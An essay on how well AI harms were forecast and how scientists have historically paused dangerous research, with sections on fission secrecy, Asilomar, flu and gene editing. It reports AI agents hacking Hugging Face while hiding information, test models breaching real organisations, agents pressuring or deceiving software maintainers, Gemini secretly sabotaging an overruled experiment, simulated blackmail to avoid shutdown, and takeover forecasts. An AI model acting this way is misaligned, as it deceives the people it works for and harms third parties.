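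A closer precedent came in September 2024, when OpenAI's report on its o1 model described a security test in which the model used a fault in the test's set-up, which its testers had overlooked, to reach the answer in an unintended way. The model did not attack anyone outside the test. The first known breach of a real organisation by an AI system under test came about 19 months later. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

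METR (2026) acknowledges that the data on the Hugging Face attack did not include all the relevant activity, and that the transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read them. The attacking agents' motives are also open to interpretation. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that they were only trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This would make the behaviour less mysterious, but it would not change the damage to Hugging Face.

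Other incidents involved pressure on individuals. In 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a widely used piece of open-source software, to make him accept a change he had rejected. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls this a real-world warning sign. Some of the same researchers had reported in June 2025 that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional user in simulations to avoid being shut down. Their warning came about eight months before the attack, although an outsider can't tell how far the agent's owner had encouraged its behaviour.

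In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a challenge to an agent running Anthropic's Claude. When a software maintainer stood in its way, the agent deceived him and invented a supporter to back up its request, according to Paul Christiano's account, reported by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

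How common such behaviour is depends on what people count. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future cites a report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include the hacking of an Australian government website, but a problematic step may not have harmed anyone. In October 2026 Christiano said that the Hugging Face attack and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, but he worries about the same behaviour in much more powerful systems.

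### Harms that have not come so far

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to spread political lies, and the fear peaked in 2024, when billions of people were due to vote. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because AI had made fakes easy to produce.

Days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 AI fakes that spread widely during Britain's general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during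 that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but the Turing Institute's independent count was also low.

Warnings may have helped to prevent the predicted flood of election deepfakes. Meta said that its image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading politicians in the month before the US election. But anyone determined to deceive could have used other tools. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of its cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. It concluded that the supply of lies had never been the main limit on misinformation, which fits the evidence better than the idea that safeguards prevented a flood. However, the 2024 elections tested only that year's tools, and later ones may be more persuasive.

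In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might fill the gaps in knowledge that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. Three years later, there has been no known attack of this kind. But Amodei was predicting what AI would make possible, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence against his prediction.

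The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks over eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

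The trial had too few successes to detect a modest effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Nobody has published a similar trial with later models, which can complete much longer tasks.

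Researchers have also warned of AI systems that secretly sabotage the work of an AI company. Lynch and colleagues simulated a project in which managers had overruled a model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model interfered once, and ten more never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and Gemini often wrote that it might be in a test, so the rates don't predict what happens in real companies. Chan and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems survive outside their operators' computers as networks that people struggle to contain, though no such network is publicly known.

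### Did anyone foresee dependence on chatbots?

The lists of harms that AI researchers consulted most often barely mentioned lonely people coming to rely on chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered deliberate attacks, and *Concrete Problems* covered technical accidents. Such reliance fits neither category, because nobody is attacking and the software is working normally.

But the warning was decades old. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, and his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to such a program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In December 2021 Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind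 warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people who see a chatbot as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

In March 2023, 15 months after that paper and 47 years after Weizenbaum's book, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot for six weeks. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Press reports of such delusions multiplied in 2025, and several families sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers.

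The size of the harm is hard to judge. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so these are estimates of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT rather than how many it harmed.

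OpenAI identified the risk of emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release, even though it had foreseen a closely related harm.

Few real harms from AI seem to have been wholly unforeseen. People are more likely to have missed details, such as the agents' readiness to sacrifice their own results for the group. People who write about AI safety had long discussed collusion between AI systems, but usually as a strategy that powerful systems would adopt for their own ends.

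### How much notice did company thresholds give?

AI companies set capability thresholds so that they can act before a harm occurs. OpenAI's framework has two main levels in cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it could remove the limits on how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.

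In December 2025 OpenAI said that its coming models might reach a High rating. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) explains that this was a precaution and that tests had not proved the rating. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began giving selected customers access two days later.

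OpenAI therefore moved from High to Critical in about seven months. The complete response in the previous section's example took 24 months, more than three times as long, although defenders can fix many software flaws faster. People outside the company had less than four weeks between the first public hint of a Critical model and the start of its release. OpenAI used some of that time to restrict access to the model's full hacking abilities.

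The ratings included no specific warning of the Hugging Face attack, which began 27 days before OpenAI first said that a model might be Critical. A High rating indicated that a model could automate attacks. But the levels describe how much a model could help an attacker, and the safeguards for High mainly concern releasing the model to customers. The agents in July were still inside the company, and no human attacker was involved.

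### What seemed implausible a year earlier

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. According to the text he and Wiblin published, he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military.

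Part of Christiano's evidence was how quickly AI systems had done things that they had seemed far from doing. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, they had gone from doing less than 2% of the jobs acceptably to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Christiano also argued that AI had achieved more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. He called this an "extremely alarming warning shot" because machine-learning research resembles mathematics and could speed up in the same way, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports. He acknowledged that machine-learning research is messier and needs more computing power.

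The general idea was not new to Christiano. In his February 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he warned his audience that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end" (Christiano, 2023). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016, except for the timing (thezvi, 2026).

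That exception is important because Christiano's own sense of the timing has changed quickly. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In mid-November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies did not slow down. The two risk questions differ slightly, but his answer for the coming year roughly doubled in two months.

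Christiano accepts that he has no quantitative model or reference class, and says any number he gives is a subjective opinion. Forecasters should revise their estimates when striking evidence arrives, but his revision suggests that an estimate of this kind may not hold long enough to plan around. Outsiders also cannot check all of his evidence. He says that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results. Infobae also relays a comment by the technology site Gizmodo that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

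In August 2026, Cotra made a checkable forecast that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

### Hindsight and vague warnings

Old warnings seem better in hindsight than they were. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

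A search for early warnings has a similar bias. So many people have written about AI's dangers that anyone who starts with a harm and looks backwards will nearly always find someone who predicted it. It is fairer to start with a list of warnings made in advance and check what happened. Of four warnings in the 2018 report, voice fraud came quickly, automated hacking came late, and AI fakes in elections did less damage than people feared. No known attack resembles the fourth, a scenario in which a cleaning robot carrying a bomb recognises a government minister's face and kills her.

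Vague warnings also cannot be proven wrong. Wiener's advice to be sure of a machine's purpose would apply to a runaway boat, a dishonest trading program or an attack on Hugging Face, but it gave nobody a reason to check a particular system in a particular year.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of rejecting a warning because nobody can say exactly how the danger would come about. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls that critics used to say AI would become powerful only if companies could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then found the money by ordinary means. His example shows that a missing step in the explanation is weak evidence against a warning, but it doesn't make every such warning likely to come true.

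The table separates general warnings from the first specific one, meaning a warning or demonstration that closely resembled what later happened.

| Harm | Early general warning | First specific warning | First documented case | Notice from the specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with synthetic voices | 2018 | February 2018 | March 2019 | 13 months |
| Break-ins carried out largely by AI | 2018 | February 2024 | August 2025 | 18 months |
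| AI under test breaking into real organisations | 1993 | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Cheating on a test that harms outsiders | 1960 | June 2025 | July 2026 | 13 months |
| Harmful reliance on chatbots | 1976 | December 2021 | March 2023 | 15 months |

General warnings came up to 66 years before the event, and specific ones came 13 to 19 months before it. The range for specific warnings is narrow partly because of how the table is built. A warning can closely resemble an event only once the technology nearly exists, and choosing different warnings would give different intervals. The table also has only five cases. Still, 13 to 19 months is about as long as it takes to build the eighteen-month safeguard in the first section, which leaves no time to notice the problem or agree on what to do. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows between 9-fold and 27-fold in that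 time.

The cases support a limited version of the claim that people cannot foresee what AI will do. People have predicted the kinds of harm well, the forms those harms took less well, and their timing badly. They have also feared harms that did not happen, so a government that acted on every warning would have wasted some effort. The known damage from the 2026 agent incidents has been small, so the cases cannot show whether people would get similar warning of a much larger harm.

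Some safeguards don't require anyone to foresee what form a harm will take. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines without an internet connection. That precaution might have protected Hugging Face even if nobody at OpenAI had imagined 700 agents working together.

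## Have the people doing dangerous research slowed it down?

Scientists can stop work that looks risky without knowing exactly what would go wrong, so restraint could protect people even when nobody foresees the specific harm. The argument in the first section depends on restraint having done so in the past, which the record only partly supports. Scientists have several times held back a particular experiment or result, usually for a few weeks to a few years, but they have rarely held back a whole field that a government or an industry wanted to advance.

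People can slow research in six ways:

- They refuse to do the work, or they leave.
- They publish results late, in part or not at all.
- They warn outsiders, such as journalists, politicians or the public.
- They are few and take years to train, so a project can grow only as fast as it finds staff.
- They notice dangers while doing the work.
- They need the agreement of colleagues, journals and funders, any of whom can object.

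A shortage of trained people slows research whether or not anyone is worried about it. The other five depend on somebody's judgement, and that person may decide to go faster.

### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to slow the spread of a dangerous idea before most of his colleagues believed in it. In 1933 he began to wonder whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, with each atom that broke up releasing particles that broke up others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. After learning in January 1939 that scientists had split the uranium atom, he asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

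The plan nearly worked because so few people could do the experiments. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), only two groups, at Columbia University in New York and in Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris, were then testing whether splitting uranium releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Both found that it does. The Columbia group sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March 1939, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Enrico Fermi, the group's leading physicist, thought secrecy was wrong, but gave way to Szilard and another colleague and asked the journal to delay publishing them. Prominent British physicists promised to help.

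Joliot's team refused to withhold its results. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. They feared losing credit, and with it money for research on nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the result. On 7 April they sent the journal *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Columbia soon released its own papers for publication, after holding them for about three weeks. After the French estimate appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments to uranium.

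The second attempt went better because Europe was by then at war. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. That June the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. This addressed the worry about credit that had helped defeat the plan in 1939.

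German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace wrote a report on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

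Szilard wanted to slow only Germany's research. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. The secrecy of 1940 is good evidence that scientists can withhold their results from an enemy, but weak evidence about whether they would give up a weapon their own side wanted.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, called her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz dropped it. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter.

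This restraint was demanding, because Mertz came close to being the first person to clone a gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how she found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA in 1972, used it to join the tumour virus's DNA to bacterial DNA, and then destroyed the product instead of putting it into bacteria. Nine months later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used her method to copy combined DNA inside bacteria. They worked with genes for antibiotic resistance and, later that year, frog genes, both of which worried people less than a tumour virus did. Mertz and Berg's restraint therefore changed which genes were cloned first and lost them the credit for cloning, but it barely delayed the technique.

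In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment, one that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and one that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules. The pause had lasted seven months. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everybody kept to it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in America, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

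Grace found that social pressure was the main reason scientists held back. It also helped that the field was small, that its most respected members led the effort, and that journals and the National Academy of Sciences backed them. On the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists might owe if their experiments hurt someone. The talk frightened the audience, which approved recommendations the next day. Many scientists also hoped to avoid regulation by outsiders. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that the scientists feared public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

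The same people were worse at noticing danger in their own work. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all observed that scientists considered their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who raised the alarm partly because he had nothing to lose by it, told Grace that he would probably have explained away the risk if the experiment had been his. This weakens the idea that researchers naturally watch for danger.

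### Did Asilomar restrain anyone?

Admirers see Asilomar as an example of scientists taking responsibility. Others see it as a way to keep the public and politicians out, and some biologists remember it as a needless interruption. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, in Rice Magazine, reports that the historian Luis Campos set out these competing readings at an anniversary meeting. Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any law on the subject.

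Yi gives the strongest evidence against the admirers. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, and presented the patent as a way to enforce safety. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His group discovered the breach on 4 February, kept studying the clones for about a month, and later destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in those years wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology.

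That judgement is fair for the race to make insulin, but too harsh for the whole episode. Cloning natural human DNA required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided this requirement by building an artificial gene, which the rules did not cover, and in 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Its route was legal and probably safer, so the rules steered research away from the work they classed as riskiest, much as Pollack's call had done.

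Outsiders imposed a pause of similar length. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a televised meeting on a possible ban, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council then halted the riskier experiments for about seven months while a board of mostly non-scientists studied them.

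Nobody can tell whether Asilomar would have worked against a real danger, because the feared organisms never appeared. Grace thinks the scientists could have moved experiments into stricter categories if the evidence had looked worse, but she is unsure whether they would have shut down much of their field on suspicion of a moderate public risk. They agreed to the seven-month pause knowing it would probably end.

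### Pauses in research on influenza

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

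The voluntary pause began after the teams had made the viruses, and it lasted a year. Its organisers ended it in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their rules. The attempt to keep the teams' methods private was shorter. The journals had published both papers in full by the summer of 2012, after the advisory board changed its mind.

The US government imposed the next pause. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and a group of scientists publicly called for limits on the most dangerous experiments. That October the government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious. The order halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government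 adopted a new system for reviewing such proposals.

The funders' pause lasted more than three times as long as the scientists' own, and the researchers it affected had no choice. It covered only American public money, so laboratories with other funding could carry on. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, list the funding moratorium among the events that seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, though they argue from the early history of the NIH's DNA rules that self-regulation is possible. The two flu pauses suggest that scientists and funders have different roles, since some of the scientists gave the warning and the funders responded by delaying the research.

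### Cloned and edited babies

No one has shown that a cloned human exists, almost thirty years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. A company linked to a religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never let anyone test the claim. This is the longest period of apparent restraint in any of these cases, and the hardest to attribute to people's choices.

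Cloning was very difficult. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die early or have serious defects. In January 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first two monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. By then, dozens of countries had banned human cloning, partly because it revolted scientists and the public. But few people wanted it, since couples who cannot conceive have other options, so this restraint has not been tested against much demand.

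Editing the genes of human embryos was a harder test of the norm, because by 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy. Any change would pass to the child's descendants. In March 2015 a group of biologists that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise Asilomar, asked scientists not to attempt embryo editing in patients. An international meeting that December said that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had settled questions of safety and society had broadly agreed.

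In November 2018, less than four years after the first call for restraint, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui had told several scientists abroad about his plans or results. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised the alarm publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a gene-edited baby outside his project.

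The norm probably stopped many others in those years, since numerous laboratories had the skills and did not use them in this way. But a norm against ever doing something fails the first time anyone breaks it. Suppose that each group in a field independently has a 90% chance of holding back in a given year. The chance that nobody goes ahead is 81% with two groups, as with fission in early 1939, but 12% with 20 groups and almost nil with 100. Real groups influence one another, which can make restraint more reliable than this, but the calculation shows why the size of a field matters so much. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists a small field among the conditions that make self-governance more likely, along with obvious risks, a threat of government action, and support from journals and eminent scientists. It found only six cases that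 somewhat resemble AI.

### Stopping before the thing exists

Life uses molecules of a particular handedness, with proteins built from left-handed parts and DNA that is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout. Some scientists hoped to build one, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules resist being broken down and might make long-lasting drugs.

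In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They had concluded that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread with few natural enemies. Several of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that line of research. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and asked funders not to pay for attempts to create one.

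Many of the researchers had started out sceptical. They changed their minds after combining their own knowledge with that of specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease, not because an experiment had revealed the danger. This is the best recent case of researchers foreseeing a harm and then holding back, and the warning came much further in advance than in the other cases. The organisers of Asilomar were concerned with experiments that people could already do, and Grace found no sign that they had prepared for dangers many years away.

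Mirror life is also easy to give up. No company depends on it, no army is known to want it, and the scientists who warned against it would still allow work on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. It is too early to count the warning as a success, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now even without it.

### When people carried on

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned of this in late 1944 and left. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project on moral grounds.

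According to CERN Courier, few others even asked whether to continue once Germany faced defeat, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Rotblat later recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not persuade them.

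Secrecy also blocked most other ways to slow the work. Most of the 125,000 did not know what they were making, so they could not notice the danger or warn anyone. The scientists who did know objected mainly to the bomb's use. In June 1945 Szilard and other researchers in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the weapon before using it, and in July Szilard gathered 70 signatures on a petition, but neither effort changed the plan. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report which concludes from this history that experts can't reliably influence such decisions unless they make the decisions themselves. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that experts need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. This claim fits the evidence better, because scientists did affect events when they controlled what the journals printed.

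The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the government had promised to give up such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made weapons under the cover of civilian drug research. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, sought money by arguing to the country's leaders that new genetic methods could produce better weapons, while American biologists agreed to pause some experiments with the same methods.

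Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet biological weapons programme had about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. Workers noticed its dangers, and some died from them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in October 1989, was the first senior insider to expose the programme to the West, some 16 years after Biopreparat began. Having so many people involved therefore did not guarantee an early warning, though one person eventually gave Western governments the evidence to press for the programme to end.

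In the United States, by contrast, President Nixon ended the offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists had campaigned for this, and generals doubted that the weapons were much use. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues were taught that the Americans had only pretended to stop. Scientists who believe that a rival is racing are hard to restrain, and secrecy makes it hard to correct them when they are wrong, as the Manhattan Project's scientists were about Germany for two years.

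### Was it the people?

Researchers' restraint delayed the work only if it would otherwise have moved faster. The table shows how long each piece of work stopped and what else was holding it back.

| Work held back | How long | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's fission papers, 1939 | About 3 weeks | None of importance |
| American fission results, from 1940 | Until after the war for some | War, then official secrecy |
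| Two kinds of recombinant-DNA experiment, 1974–75 | 7 months | Fear of regulation and lawsuits |
| Making flu more transmissible, 2012–13 | 1 year | Pressure from governments |
| Similar work with US public money, 2014–17 | 3 years 2 months | The government ordered it |
| Birth of gene-edited children, 2015–18 | 3 years 8 months | Safety problems; law in some countries |
| Birth of a cloned child, since 1997 | Almost 30 years so far | Difficulty, law, little demand |

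Delays were longer when more causes besides the scientists' own restraint held the research back. When scientists could do the work, wanted to do it and faced no order to stop, restraint lasted between three weeks and a year. The gene-editing norm lasted longer, but a cautious scientist would have waited anyway for medical reasons. These are only a few cases, chosen because they are famous, so they show a rough pattern at most.

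Restraint by scientists and restraint by law often went together, though, because one produced the other. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three technologies that people held back despite large benefits: nuclear power, blocking sunlight to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It concludes that social norms can strongly restrain a technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young.

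Research on cooling the planet shows that a small community can hold back its own work for decades, then quickly stop doing so. By AI Impacts' dating, scientists proposed the idea in 1974 and treated it as a taboo until 2006. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Nobody had repealed a law or solved a technical problem, so the earlier shortage of research was mostly the scientists' own doing. Their restraint lasted 32 years, far longer than any pause in the table that was mostly due to people. But researchers neglected many ideas in those decades, and some may simply not have been interested in this one.

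AI Impacts points out a weakness in its own evidence. Society as a whole stood to gain from these technologies, but it is unclear who could have made money from them. A power company, for example, is not paid for the lung disease that its nuclear plants prevent. But Genentech could sell insulin, and it found a way around the rules within about two years. If profit erodes restraint this quickly, restraint was weakest in the cases most like AI, where a few companies expect to earn enormous sums.

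A shortage of skilled people may have slowed dangerous research more than conscience did, though this is hard to measure. The Nazi government drove out many physicists who might have helped it build a bomb. Szilard left Germany in 1933, and Fermi fled fascist Italy to protect his Jewish wife. Both later worked on the American bomb. Historians usually explain Germany's failure by cost, poor organisation and the 1942 decision not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and nobody can say how much difference the lost physicists would have made. Still, building a bomb or an anthrax arsenal took years and many trained people, which gave rivals and inspectors time to react even when nobody on the inside objected.

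### How strong is the historical premise?

None of the well-documented cases shows researchers permanently giving up work that was feasible, valuable to a powerful sponsor and believed to be within a rival's reach, so it is too strong to say that scientists used to stop dangerous research. Some also pushed such work forward, Szilard out of fear and Ovchinnikov out of ambition. Rotblat's colleagues mostly stayed on the Manhattan Project for ordinary reasons.

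The evidence better supports the weaker claim that people can redirect dangerous research or delay it. Individuals such as Pollack and Mertz have steered research away from its riskiest forms. Small groups have delayed research by months or years, and some used the time well. The biologists of 1974 spent their seven-month pause preparing safety rules, and American officials ended their three-year pause with a new review system. Such delays are useful if a safeguard takes about eighteen months to build. The three-week delay in 1939 achieved nothing, because the physicists had no plan beyond persuading the French.

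Historians probably underestimate everyday restraint, because they rarely hear of the student who quietly chose another topic or the grant proposal that a colleague talked someone out of submitting. Secret programmes that no one has exposed have the opposite effect, making restraint look more common than it was. In 1988, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons would have looked like a success because the Soviet Biopreparat programme was still secret.

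## Would people still slow dangerous research if AI did the work?

Most of the ways researchers have slowed dangerous work depend on projects needing many people, so automation would weaken them. Company leaders and governments could still stop such work, and in 2026 two leading AI companies paused some of their own research. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, and most followed a security failure.

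Automation would affect each of the six ways in the previous section differently.

| How people slow research | What changes if AI does the work |
|---|---|
| Refusing or leaving | Fewer people are in a position to refuse, and a company can train AI systems to refuse less |
| Holding back results | Little, since companies already keep much of their best work private |
| Warning outsiders | Fewer people know enough to give a warning |
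| Being few and slow to train | Companies need more chips instead of more staff |
| Noticing dangers | Agents leave more records, but people read a smaller share of them and lose practice |
| Needing others' agreement | A leader has far fewer people to persuade |

### A project that needs few people

Seizing a country takes soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. One person or a very small group could then take power, even in an established democracy.

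The argument also applies to research. The workers on the Manhattan Project could have stopped it by refusing to work, though hardly any refused. An AI company that had automated its research would need only enough people to set the goals and keep the data centres running.

The argument depends on AI systems reliably obeying, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. If a leader replaced people with such systems, the plan could go badly wrong. That would not be very reassuring, because a system that departs from its orders at random may do something worse than its leader intended.

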